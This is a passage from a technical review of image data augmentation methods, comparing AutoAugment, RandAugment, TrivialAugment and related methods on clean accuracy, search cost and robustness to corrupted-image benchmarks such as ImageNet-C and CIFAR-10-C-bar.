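To rule out differences in training, Müller and Hutter ran five methods in the same code, using the published policies of AutoAugment, Fast AutoAugment and RandAugment. The table gives their average accuracies for Wide-ResNet-28-10 in percent, with 95% confidence intervals. The SVHN models were trained without the dataset's extra images. "Wide" is the space with RandAugment's 14 operations but much larger ranges.

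| Method | Augmentation space | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | its own | 97.31 ± 0.22 | 82.91 ± 0.41 | 97.99 ± 0.06 |
| Fast AutoAugment | its own | 97.43 ± 0.09 | 83.27 ± 0.13 | not run |
| RandAugment | its own | 97.12 ± 0.14 | 83.10 ± 0.32 | 98.06 ± 0.04 |
| UniformAugment | its own | 97.46 ± 0.14 | 83.08 ± 0.27 | 98.05 ± 0.04 |
| TrivialAugment | RandAugment's | 97.46 ± 0.09 | 83.54 ± 0.12 | 98.05 ± 0.02 |
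| TrivialAugment | Wide | 97.46 ± 0.06 | 84.33 ± 0.17 | 98.11 ± 0.03 |

On CIFAR-10 most of the intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish a ranking of the methods, though RandAugment is clearly behind the others. However, Müller and Hutter could not reproduce RandAugment's published accuracies on any of the three datasets. Their figures are about 0.2 points lower, even after several changes to the setup, so RandAugment may be somewhat better than its results in the table.

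On CIFAR-100, TrivialAugment with wide ranges beats AutoAugment by 1.4 points and RandAugment by 1.2, and both gaps are much larger than the intervals. AutoAugment was at a disadvantage because its policy came from a search on CIFAR-10, whereas Cubuk and colleagues had tuned RandAugment's N and M on CIFAR-100 itself.

When TrivialAugment drew at random from AutoAugment's operations and ranges, it scored slightly higher than AutoAugment's searched policy on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It reached 98.04% on SVHN, where a search seemed to have the most to gain, compared with 97.99% for AutoAugment. It scored 97.55% on CIFAR-10 and 83.34% on CIFAR-100. Using the same operations and ranges, it also beat Fast AutoAugment by about 0.1 points on both CIFAR datasets. Several of these differences are within the confidence intervals.

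Müller and Hutter also recreated the setup of Adversarial AutoAugment, which trains on eight altered copies of every batch. With a Wide-ResNet-28-10, TrivialAugment reached 98.04% on CIFAR-10 and 84.62% on CIFAR-100, compared with the published 98.10% and 84.51% for the adversarial method. On CIFAR, the adversarial method's high accuracy therefore seems to come from the eight copies, with no measurable gain from rewarding hard policies. Müller and Hutter did not repeat this test on ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues had found that the reward added 1.1 points.

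Christensen and colleagues found that the usual CIFAR-10 training setup can hide differences between methods, so the ties on that dataset are weaker evidence than they look.

### The cost of searching, and an exhaustive grid

Müller and Hutter estimate the cost of each search as a multiple of one full training run.

| Method | Search cost (training runs) |
|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 40 to 800 |
| RandAugment | 4 to 80 |
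| Fast AutoAugment | 1 |
| TrivialAugment | 0 |

AutoAugment's figure varies so much because its search takes the same time whichever network uses the result. On the graphics card used for the estimates, the search would take about 1,600 hours, while training takes a little over 2 hours for a Wide-ResNet-40-2 and about 41 for a Shake-Shake network. RandAugment's tuning time depends on how many values of N and M a user tries. Xiao and colleagues estimate that trying all 18 combinations for ResNet-50 on ImageNet took about 1,750 GPU-hours, compared with 108 for a single training run. Reusing a published policy avoids this computation, but there may not be one for a new dataset or network.

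No published RandAugment settings existed for Wide-ResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10, so Müller and Hutter searched for them exhaustively. They trained the network with all 90 combinations of three values of N and 30 of M, compared them on 10,000 held-out images, and retrained with the best combination. RandAugment reached 96.42 ± 0.09% accuracy after these 91 training runs, while TrivialAugment reached 96.62 ± 0.09% with the same augmentation space and a single run.

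The search may have come second, despite being so thorough, because the winner among its 90 combinations was lucky. Another possible reason is that every combination on the grid has a fixed magnitude, so none could have matched TrivialAugment's mixture of strengths.

The result may not hold for other networks. Christensen and colleagues tuned RandAugment over 16 combinations of settings on a small, fast-training network. With the augmentation space they had designed, RandAugment reached 95.32 ± 0.12% on CIFAR-10, against 95.21 ± 0.17% for TrivialAugment, so tuning brought no clear gain in that test but did not lower accuracy.

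### Wider ranges and random choice

TrivialAugment's lead of 1.2 points over RandAugment on CIFAR-100 comes from two changes. Switching to one random operation at a random magnitude, with the magnitude ranges unchanged, raised accuracy from 83.10% to 83.54%. Widening the ranges then raised it to 84.33%, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the lead. If RandAugment's published 83.3% is the fairer baseline, the first change adds only about 0.2 points.

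The Wide space allows rotations of up to 135 degrees and is much more drastic than RandAugment's. The table shows TrivialAugment's accuracy with both sets of ranges. The last row comes from Christensen and colleagues and the others from Müller and Hutter.

| Dataset and network | RandAugment's ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 83.54 ± 0.12 | 84.33 ± 0.17 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-40-2 | 79.99 ± 0.16 | 79.86 ± 0.19 |
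| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 97.46 ± 0.09 | 97.46 ± 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-40-2 | 96.62 ± 0.09 | 96.32 ± 0.05 |
| SVHN, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 98.05 ± 0.02 | 98.11 ± 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10, 500 epochs without Cutout | 97.51 ± 0.10 | 97.81 ± 0.09 |

The wide ranges helped the larger network on CIFAR-100 and hurt the smaller one on CIFAR-10. Cubuk and colleagues likewise found that larger networks needed a higher magnitude in RandAugment. The wide ranges also helped on CIFAR-10 once Christensen and colleagues removed Cutout and trained for longer.

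The width of the ranges is therefore a strength setting, even though TrivialAugment has no parameter for it. With the wide ranges, Wide-ResNet-40-2 scores 96.32%, slightly below the 96.42% of the exhaustively tuned RandAugment. Müller and Hutter used the wide ranges throughout their main comparison with published results, even where the narrower ones would have done better. A user who wants the best accuracy still has to choose between them, because a single default will not suit every network.

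The wide ranges produce some useless images. A CIFAR picture is 32 pixels wide, and the largest sideways shift is also 32 pixels, which moves the whole picture out of the frame. The network then trains on a blank image that still has its original label. Only about one image in 200 gets the largest shift in either direction, but about 7% lose half the picture or more.

Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, tested whether such images do harm. They lowered the label's confidence for stronger alterations, so a badly distorted ship might count as 70% "ship" with the rest spread over the other classes. One version based the confidence on studies of how well people recognize rotated, faint or partly hidden objects. With it, a Wide-ResNet-28-4 reached 96.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80.2% on CIFAR-100, the same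 as with ordinary labels. Softening the labels helped when the network trained with only one type of operation, but the benefit disappeared as the researchers added more types, so a few wrong labels apparently matter little when the alterations are varied.

UniformAugment loses accuracy with wide ranges, which shows that the tolerance for them has limits. A quarter of its images receive two operations, and ranges that are safe for one operation are probably too wide for two, because two drastic changes together may leave little to recognize. Its wide ranges also include a Cutout square of up to 60% of the image's width, on top of the usual Cutout.

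### Fixed random policies and fresh draws

In AutoAugment's own ablation, random policies had an error of 3.1% and the searched policy 2.6%, which appears to contradict these results. The likely reason is that each random policy was a list of 25 sub-policies drawn before training and kept fixed throughout.

Such a list holds 50 operations. AutoAugment's 16 operations and 10 magnitudes make 160 combinations, and 50 random draws cover about 43 of them on average, so the network trains on the same quarter or so of the combinations for 200 epochs. TrivialAugment draws a new operation and magnitude for every image in every epoch. It has 14 × 31 = 434 equally likely pairs, so with 50,000 training images each pair comes up about 115 times per epoch.

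UniformAugment is the closest test of this explanation. Like a random AutoAugment policy, it applies up to two operations with random probabilities and magnitudes, and its list of operations is nearly the same. The main difference is that it draws everything afresh for each image. In Müller and Hutter's setup, the random method was no longer behind AutoAugment, with an error of 2.5% against 2.7%.

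The two experiments used different code, so the comparison is not fully controlled. An independent repetition of AutoAugment's ablation found fixed random policies only about 0.1 points behind the searched one, which leaves a smaller gap to explain. None of these experiments directly compared training with fixed draws to training with fresh ones. But the explanation fits earlier results, in which accuracy rose as AutoAugment and Fast AutoAugment combined more sub-policies.

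Müller and Hutter also examined which kinds of variety matter. On CIFAR-10, leaving out four randomly chosen operations of the 14 made almost no difference to a Wide-ResNet-40-2. Accuracy fell slowly as they removed more. They then restricted the magnitudes for Wide-ResNet-28-10, using RandAugment's ranges:

| Magnitudes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 only | 97.45 | 82.98 | 98.16 |
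| 0 and 30 | 97.51 | 83.46 | 98.02 |
| 0, 15 and 30 | 97.46 | 83.43 | 98.04 |
| 0 to 30 | 97.46 | 83.54 | 98.05 |

The TrivialAugment paper concludes from this that randomness in the strengths appears to be very important, but the evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-100, using a single strength lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point, and adding a second recovers most of the loss. On CIFAR-10 the choice makes no difference, and on SVHN always using the maximum strength works best. The paper suggests this is because drastic colour changes nearly always leave a house number readable.

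They also interpret the results as a sign that networks need a mixture of strong and weak alterations. That interpretation holds for rotations and shears, which do nothing at magnitude 0. But *color*, *contrast*, *brightness* and *sharpness* are weakest in the middle of the scale, so adding magnitude 0 to magnitude 30 brings in a second extreme, such as very dark pictures alongside very bright ones. The gain on CIFAR-100 may therefore come as much from different alterations as from milder ones.

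### What people still have to choose

TrivialAugment draws operations at random from a list that people wrote, and a poorly chosen list can lower accuracy. Müller and Hutter tried seven augmentation spaces with Wide-ResNet-28-10. Six of them scored between 97.42% and 97.55% on CIFAR-10 and between 97.97% and 98.11% on SVHN. The seventh and largest, which combined all of AutoAugment's operations with blurring, smoothing and flips in both directions, scored 97.24% on CIFAR-10 and 97.63% on SVHN.

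Flipping images lowers accuracy on SVHN by about 0.4 points, because flipped digits are no longer proper digits and some resemble other ones. The choice between AutoAugment, RandAugment and TrivialAugment changes accuracy on that dataset by only about 0.1 points. A search could learn to avoid a harmful operation, but a random method can't. Random choice matches searching on these benchmarks partly because researchers had already removed most of the harmful operations.

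Shrestha and colleagues similarly interpret RandAugment's success as evidence that the variety of operations matters more than the sophistication of the search. Individual operations can still matter a good deal, even in an established set. Xiao and colleagues used RandAugment's 14 operations in their own method and found that removing *solarize* lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 0.57 points and removing *translate-y* lowered it by 0.53, while removing *identity* raised it by 0.13.

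Müller and Hutter found no image classification task on which TrivialAugment failed. On Stanford Cars, it reached 92.77 ± 0.12% accuracy, compared with 92.47 ± 0.17% for RandAugment with its ImageNet settings and 90.21% without either method. They also tested a version of CIFAR-10 with a black square covering part of every image. TrivialAugment reached 95.72 ± 0.09% on it, and RandAugment reached 95.52 ± 0.18% after tuning over its full grid.

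TrivialAugment did not work for object detection without tuning, and Müller and Hutter recommend it only for classification. It also trailed RandAugment by about 0.4 points on both vision transformers in the comparison by Touvron and colleagues. For images very unlike the standard benchmarks, Müller and Hutter suggest tuning a method such as Population Based Augmentation if there is enough computing time.

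Their tests all measure clean accuracy. Even the version of CIFAR-10 with black squares involves no shift, because the training images have the squares too. Siedel and colleagues measured accuracy under synthetic shift. Their Wide-ResNet-28-4, trained with TrivialAugment, correctly classified 96.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 87.1% of images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

### ImageNet and Sample-aware RandAugment

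On ImageNet, TrivialAugment reached 78.07 ± 0.27% accuracy with ResNet-50, averaged over five runs. AutoAugment, Fast AutoAugment and RandAugment each have a published accuracy of 77.6%. Müller and Hutter did not rerun these methods on ImageNet, and their setup seems to have been better, since it gave 77.20% with standard augmentation alone, while AutoAugment's baseline was 76.3%. TrivialAugment therefore added 0.9 points to its baseline and AutoAugment added 1.3.

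Xiao and colleagues later reran RandAugment on ResNet-50 for 270 epochs, matching TrivialAugment, instead of the original 180. It reached 78.06%, which removes TrivialAugment's lead. Müller and Hutter compared the two methods directly on EfficientNet-B1, where TrivialAugment scored 78.99 ± 0.12% and RandAugment, tuned over three magnitudes, scored 78.75 ± 0.16%. These intervals overlap, and together the two comparisons support a tie on ImageNet.

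Xiao and colleagues' own method, Sample-aware RandAugment, keeps the random choice of operations but adjusts the strength to each image. It splits every batch into two halves. The images in the first half get two random operations at random magnitudes, and the network trains on them. The updated network then classifies the second half without alterations, and each image gets a score,

score = (p · l / (‖p‖ ‖l‖))^γ,

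where p is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and l is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and γ is an adjustable exponent. The program uses the score as the magnitude, with 1 as the maximum, and trains on the altered images.

For example, take γ = 1 and an image of a ship to which the network assigns an 80% probability of being a ship and 20% of being a truck. Its score is 0.8/√(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.97, so a rotation would be 29 degrees. If the probabilities were swapped, the score would be 0.24 and the rotation 7 degrees. The method therefore distorts easy images much more than hard ones. The extra classification step makes training about 10% slower.

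With ResNet-50, Sample-aware RandAugment reached 78.31% on ImageNet, 0.24 points above TrivialAugment. The lead is too small to be certain. Xiao and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.09 over three runs, which corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly ±0.22. Their result could be as low as 78.1%, while TrivialAugment's interval extends up to 78.3%. The setups also differ, since Xiao and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually, whereas Müller and Hutter lowered it in three steps and added the standard colour distortions. Xiao and colleagues took TrivialAugment's figure from its paper, so the two methods have not been compared in the same setup.

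The comparison with the rerun RandAugment is fairer. Sample-aware RandAugment beat it by 0.25 points on ResNet-50 and, with 81.11%, by 0.68 points on the deeper ResNet-200. On Food101, a dataset of food photographs, it led by 1.1 points, though RandAugment used its ImageNet settings there without further tuning.

The gain may not come mainly from adapting the strength to each image. On CIFAR-100, using random magnitudes for both halves of the batch gave 83.93%, and the full method gave 84.64%. Xiao and colleagues also set γ to zero, which makes every score 1 and gives all images in the second half the maximum strength, however easy or hard they are. This gave 84.44%. About 0.5 of the 0.7 points therefore came from stronger augmentation in half of the batch, and only 0.2 from matching the strength to the image. The full method's figure is also the best of the six settings of γ they tried,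 which slightly favours it. TrivialAugment reached 84.33% on the same dataset and network by widening its ranges, without computing a score or setting an exponent.

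## AutoAugment on artificially corrupted images

AutoAugment, RandAugment and TrivialAugment were all originally evaluated by their accuracy on clean images. AutoAugment also improves accuracy on the artificially corrupted test images of ImageNet-C and its smaller counterpart CIFAR-10-C, but part of this gain depends on which kinds of corruption a benchmark includes.

### The benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 kinds of damage, which they call corruptions.

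| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of the corruptions imitate defects in real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise resembles the wrongly coloured pixels caused by bit errors, and pixelation comes from enlarging a small image. Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so every test image has 75 corrupted copies. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, and similar sets exist for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

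Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, because testing a network on fog after training it on fog reveals little about how it would perform on unfamiliar corruptions. They allow training with other distortions and standard augmentation.

The simplest score is the average accuracy over all corruptions and severities. Many papers also report the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, the network's total error over the five severities is divided by that of a reference network, which keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the score. The mCE is the average of these ratios, expressed as a percentage. A network that matches the reference scores 100, and lower is better.

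### AutoAugment against training on noise

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 in several ways. One version used AutoAugment's policy without its brightness and contrast sub-policies, because the benchmark also alters brightness and contrast. Another added Gaussian noise to the training images. Their 15 corruptions are the standard set with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of them.

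| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| undamaged | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 86.1 |
| shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 85.6 |
| frosted glass | 56.8 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| defocus | 84.6 | 83.7 | 92.3 |
| fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 |
| pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 70.7 |

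AutoAugment raised average accuracy on corrupted images by almost 9 points, and pixelation was the only corruption on which it did worse than ordinary training. Clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points. Yin and colleagues did not fit the line needed to calculate effective robustness, but such a small gain in clean accuracy is unlikely to explain a gain more than ten times as large on corrupted images.

Training on noise also raised average accuracy, but its mean corruption error (mCE) was 98, hardly better than the 100 of ordinary training, while AutoAugment's was 64. Noise training's mCE was this high because it did badly on corruptions that the ordinary network handled well. It made 2.4 times as many errors as the ordinary network on the contrast corruption, for example. Adversarial training had an average accuracy of 81% but an mCE of 108.

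On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on 12 of the corruptions. AutoAugment raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 58.8%, and noise training raised it to 57.4%. AutoAugment lost accuracy only on zoom blur. It gained 10 points on pixelation, the only corruption on which it had failed on CIFAR-10.

### The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues explain the uneven results of noise training by treating an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the picture, as in a sky that gets paler towards the horizon. High-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next, as in fur or film grain. Subtracting the original image from the damaged one isolates the damage, so its frequencies can be examined separately. Noise contains far more high frequencies than ordinary photographs do, and many blurs remove fine detail. Fog and contrast mostly change the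 broad pattern of light and dark.

An ordinary network uses both the fine detail and the coarse structure of an image. When Yin and colleagues filtered ImageNet's training and test images to leave only fine detail, accuracy was still above 50%, although people could hardly see anything in the pictures. With only coarse blobs of colour left, accuracy was still above 30%.

Noise in the training images makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to depend on coarse information. It then handles noise and many kinds of blur better, because these mainly damage the fine detail it no longer uses. Fog and lowered contrast do more harm than before, because they change the coarse information.

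Two experiments on CIFAR-10 support this account. When Yin and colleagues added only the lowest-frequency noise to the test images, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. They also trained a network without noise, but with a filter in front of it that removes fine detail. The filter raised accuracy from 56.8% to 87.7% on frosted glass and lowered it from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog, much the same pattern as noise training produces.

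The proposed explanation for AutoAugment is that a varied policy avoids the trade-off because it doesn't push the network towards either kind of information. The evidence for this is weaker. AutoAugment helped with corruptions of nearly every frequency, but Yin and colleagues found some frequencies at which the AutoAugment network was less robust than the ordinary one. They also did not compare more and less varied versions of the policy.

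Yin and colleagues also report a counterexample to their own theory. If frequencies were all that mattered, training on noise with the same frequencies as fog should help with fog. When they trained a network on such noise, its accuracy on fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the strongest, even though it became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns. They suspect this happened because photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail much more easily than coarse structure.

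### The minimal sample distance

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, propose instead that an augmentation helps with a corruption when the two look alike. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained networks on images made by overlaying several altered copies of the same picture. Shifts and other geometric operations greatly improved accuracy on motion blur, but colour operations didn't. None of the training images had motion blur, but overlaid shifted copies look much like it.Leaving the test corruptions out of a policy is therefore not enough to keep the test fair.

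To measure likeness, Mintun and colleagues use a network trained with standard augmentation only. Its last hidden layer turns an image x into a list of numbers h(x). The effect of an alteration t is the average change in these numbers over a sample of images:

f(t) = average over x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)].

The *minimal sample distance* between an augmentation policy and a corruption is then

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖,

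where a runs over 100,000 alterations drawn from the policy and c over random instances of the corruption. In other words, it is the distance from the typical corruption to the closest alteration the policy produced.

Measuring the distance to the closest alteration instead of the average one matters for varied policies. If a policy alters images in a hundred ways and one resembles motion blur, its average is far from motion blur but its minimal distance is small. Accuracy seems to depend on the minimal distance. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

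They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine operations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90), which resembles *solarize* because both add bright pixels to the image. For brightness it was only 0.27.

Yin and colleagues removed *brightness* and *contrast* from AutoAugment, but *equalize* and *autoContrast*, which also alter an image's contrast, fill 16 of the 50 places in its CIFAR-10 policy. This makes the gain of 13 points on the contrast corruption less surprising. In another experiment, they tested on one corruption after training on nearly all the others. This beat AutoAugment on most corruptions. On pixelation it scored 93.7% against 70.7%, presumably because blurred training images look a little like pixelated ones. AutoAugment was ahead only on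 brightness, contrast and fog, the corruptions most similar to its operations on tone.

Fog doesn't fit the new account perfectly either. Mintun and colleagues found that AutoAugment's distance to fog did not predict its error there.

### Corruptions unlike the old ones

If AutoAugment's gains on ImageNet-C come from its augmentations resembling the test corruptions, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions based on common image filters and noise patterns, and drew 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions each. On each candidate set, the error rate of a network trained with standard augmentation had to be within one percentage point of its error rate on ImageNet-C. They measured the distance from each new corruption to the nearest one in ImageNet-C and kept the ten that added most to the distance. They chose this procedure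 before looking at any augmentation method's scores.

The resulting set, ImageNet-C-bar, includes sparkles, concentric waves, checkerboards that hide parts of the picture, and distortions like those of rippling water. The same procedure produced CIFAR-10-C-bar. The table gives average accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Wide-ResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10. AugMix overlays several altered copies of an image, Patch Gaussian adds noise in square patches, Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in other styles, and DeepAugment distorts images inside another neural network.

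| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 41.9 | 42.3 | 73.0 | 72.9 |
| AutoAugment | 45.0 | 44.3 | 80.6 | 79.0 |
| AugMix | 50.8 | 47.6 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 50.7 | 43.4 | 83.0 | 76.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 47.6 | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| DeepAugment | 53.4 | 49.0 | not run | not run |

Every augmentation method did worse on the new corruptions except standard augmentation, which scored about the same. Five networks whose robustness comes mainly from architecture or extra data showed no consistent drop, so the new images are not simply harder.

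AutoAugment's accuracy fell the least, by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 7 on each for Patch Gaussian. But it also started from a lower accuracy, and AugMix remained more accurate on all four test sets. AutoAugment's lead over standard augmentation shrank from 3.1 to 2.0 points on ImageNet and from 7.6 to 6.1 on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, even those 2.0 points come almost entirely from two of the ten corruptions, blue noise and the checkerboard. Without them, AutoAugment's accuracy is 42.7%, compared with 42.6% for standard augmentation. Mintun and colleagues admit that blue noise is similar in concept to impulse noise, so their measure may have wrongly counted it as different. The checkerboard hides parts of the image, and AutoAugment's rotations and shifts also leave empty areas. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, AutoAugment improved accuracy on nine of the ten corruptions,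 and its lead is still 3.9 points without blue noise and the checkerboard.

AutoAugment's gain on the original ImageNet-C is also uncertain, because Yin and colleagues measured 7.8 points and Mintun and colleagues 3.1. Yin and colleagues left out motion blur, snow and frost, but this would explain the whole difference only if AutoAugment lowered accuracy by about 16 points on each of them. Most of the difference must come from the training or from the software that made the corrupted images.

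Similarity between training alterations and test corruptions also explains the role of variety more definitely than frequency does. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on fixed selections of AugMix's alterations. Training on the hundred or so most similar to the test corruptions gave accuracy only about one point higher than the full method, while training on the least similar gave accuracy about five points lower. Adding many irrelevant alterations therefore does little harm, and each new kind raises the chance that at least one alteration resembles an unknown corruption. The same may hold for real photographs, which would help explain why researchers disagree on whether accuracy on corrupted images predicts accuracy under natural shift.

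### Affinity and diversity

Calculating the minimal sample distance requires a known corruption. *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation* (Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues, 2021) introduced two measures that describe what a policy does to the training data, regardless of the test images.

*Affinity* shows how far the altered images lie from what an ordinary network can handle. It uses a network trained without the augmentation:

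affinity = accuracy on altered validation images / accuracy on plain validation images.

Ctrl-A uses much the same ratio to limit the strength of its operations. Affinity amounts to a corruption test turned round, with the alteration under examination instead of the network. (In an earlier version of the paper, Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, subtracted the two accuracies, so values there are zero or negative.)

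*Diversity* shows how hard the altered images are to learn:

diversity = final training loss with the augmentation / final training loss without it.

A network can fit a small, fixed set of images almost perfectly, so its training loss ends up very low. Continually training it on different versions of those images keeps the loss higher.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured affinity and diversity for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 225 on ImageNet, most of them single operations. Neither measure predicted clean accuracy by itself. Rotating half of the CIFAR-10 images by 45 degrees had an affinity below 0.83 but raised accuracy by more than 2 points. When they rotated images by 60 degrees and increased the share of images affected from 10% to 90%, affinity fell steadily, while accuracy rose and then fell. Among augmentations with the same diversity, those with higher affinity performed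 consistently better, and more diversity generally helped when affinity was the same.

They also compared the augmentations in pairs. In 99.1% of the pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet, the more accurate augmentation scored higher on affinity, diversity or both. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two measures unrelated to accuracy or to each other would meet this condition in 75% of pairs, and two that always moved in opposite directions would meet it in every pair. *DivAug* (2021), a later augmentation method, reports that affinity and diversity conflict to some extent. The comparisons with one measure held constant are more convincing, and according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024), later studies also found the best results where both measures were high.

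Fast AutoAugment raises affinity, and Adversarial AutoAugment raises diversity. Each relies on AutoAugment's list of operations and ranges for the other quality. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suggest combining the two objectives.

They also tried altering each training image only once, before training began, so the network was trained on the same altered version in every epoch. Almost all augmentations then gave lower accuracy than no augmentation. This supports the idea that TrivialAugment benefits from drawing a new alteration every time, though this experiment fixed the images rather than the list of operations.

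All of these results concern clean accuracy. Neither measure takes the test images into account, so neither can indicate whether a policy will help with fog, noise or any other specific condition.

### RandAugment and TrivialAugment on corrupted images

Random policies also improve accuracy on corrupted images. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) reports that RandAugment cut the error of a Wide-ResNet-40-2 from 30.5% to 19.7% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.1% to 46.6% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, RandAugment reduced the error by only 2.5 points.

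Yoo and Yoon argue mathematically that augmentation improves robustness when some altered images lie very close to the originals. Training then keeps the loss low all around each image, which leads to network weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. They link such "flat" solutions to lower error under shift. Their measurements only partly support the argument. On CIFAR-100, about 4% of RandAugment's images were within a small distance of the original, compared with 0.1% for PixMix, which blends images with fractals and similar patterns. But PixMix had the lower error on CIFAR-100-C, at 35.1%.

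Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) report the most informative results for TrivialAugment in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They tested a Wide-ResNet-28-4 on both the old and the new corruptions. The accuracies, in percent, are for the best of three runs.

| Test images | Standard | Mixup and CutMix | AugMix | TrivialAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 96.6 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
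| CIFAR-10-C | 71.6 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C-bar | 70.5 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4 | 82.2 | 78.8 | 81.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 48.1 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C-bar | 46.7 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 62.0 | 68.3 | 62.4 | 68.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 24.7 | 30.3 | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C-bar | 31.0 | 38.2 | 34.0 | 37.4 |

TrivialAugment beat AugMix on every test set, although AugMix was designed for robustness. TrivialAugment's lead over standard augmentation was smaller on the new corruptions, as Mintun and colleagues would predict. It fell from about 16 points to 14 on CIFAR-10, from 17 to 12 on CIFAR-100 and from 15 to 6 on Tiny ImageNet.

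The mixup and CutMix column allows a comparison with TrivialAugment at nearly equal clean accuracy. On the old corruptions, TrivialAugment was ahead by 9 to 12 points, so its gain there can't come from better clean accuracy. On the new corruptions, it was 4.0 points ahead on CIFAR-10, 0.5 ahead on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 behind on Tiny ImageNet. Much of its specific advantage on corrupted images seems to depend on which corruptions are tested.

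Gong's bachelor's thesis, *A Comparative Evaluation of Accuracy-Robustness Trade-offs in Modern Image Data Augmentation Methods* (2026), directly compared a searched policy, AutoAugment's policy for CIFAR-10, with a random one, RandAugment with N = 2 and M = 9. Gong averaged accuracy over 19 corruptions.

| Network and test set | Standard | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C | 71.3 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
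| ViT-B, CIFAR-10-C | 89.1 | 89.7 | 90.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100-C | 42.7 | 47.5 | 47.7 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100-C | 67.2 | 69.6 | 70.5 |

RandAugment was ahead in all four cases, by 0.2 to 1.5 points, so the search gave AutoAugment no visible advantage on corrupted images. The exact differences may not hold for other networks, because the ResNet-18 reached only about 85% on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images, far below what larger networks achieve with the same policies.

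Gong also tested RandAugment on PathMNIST, a set of small images of tissue slides. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 59.8% to 85.8%, but on uncorrupted images only from 84.5% to 86.0%. Four of the eight corruptions in that test change brightness or contrast, and RandAugment also makes these changes to the training images.

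## AutoAugment and RandAugment on new ImageNet test sets

AutoAugment and RandAugment both raise accuracy on artificially corrupted images. Taori and colleagues asked whether this robustness carries over to unaltered photographs. Their models include ten networks trained with AutoAugment or RandAugment, so their results also show how well the two policies work under natural distribution shift.

### 204 models under 213 conditions

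Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions. Most of the conditions are synthetic, made up of 38 sets of corrupted images at five severities each, several adversarial attacks, and ImageNet photographs rendered in other styles. The models include 78 with ordinary training, 86 with some treatment meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains.

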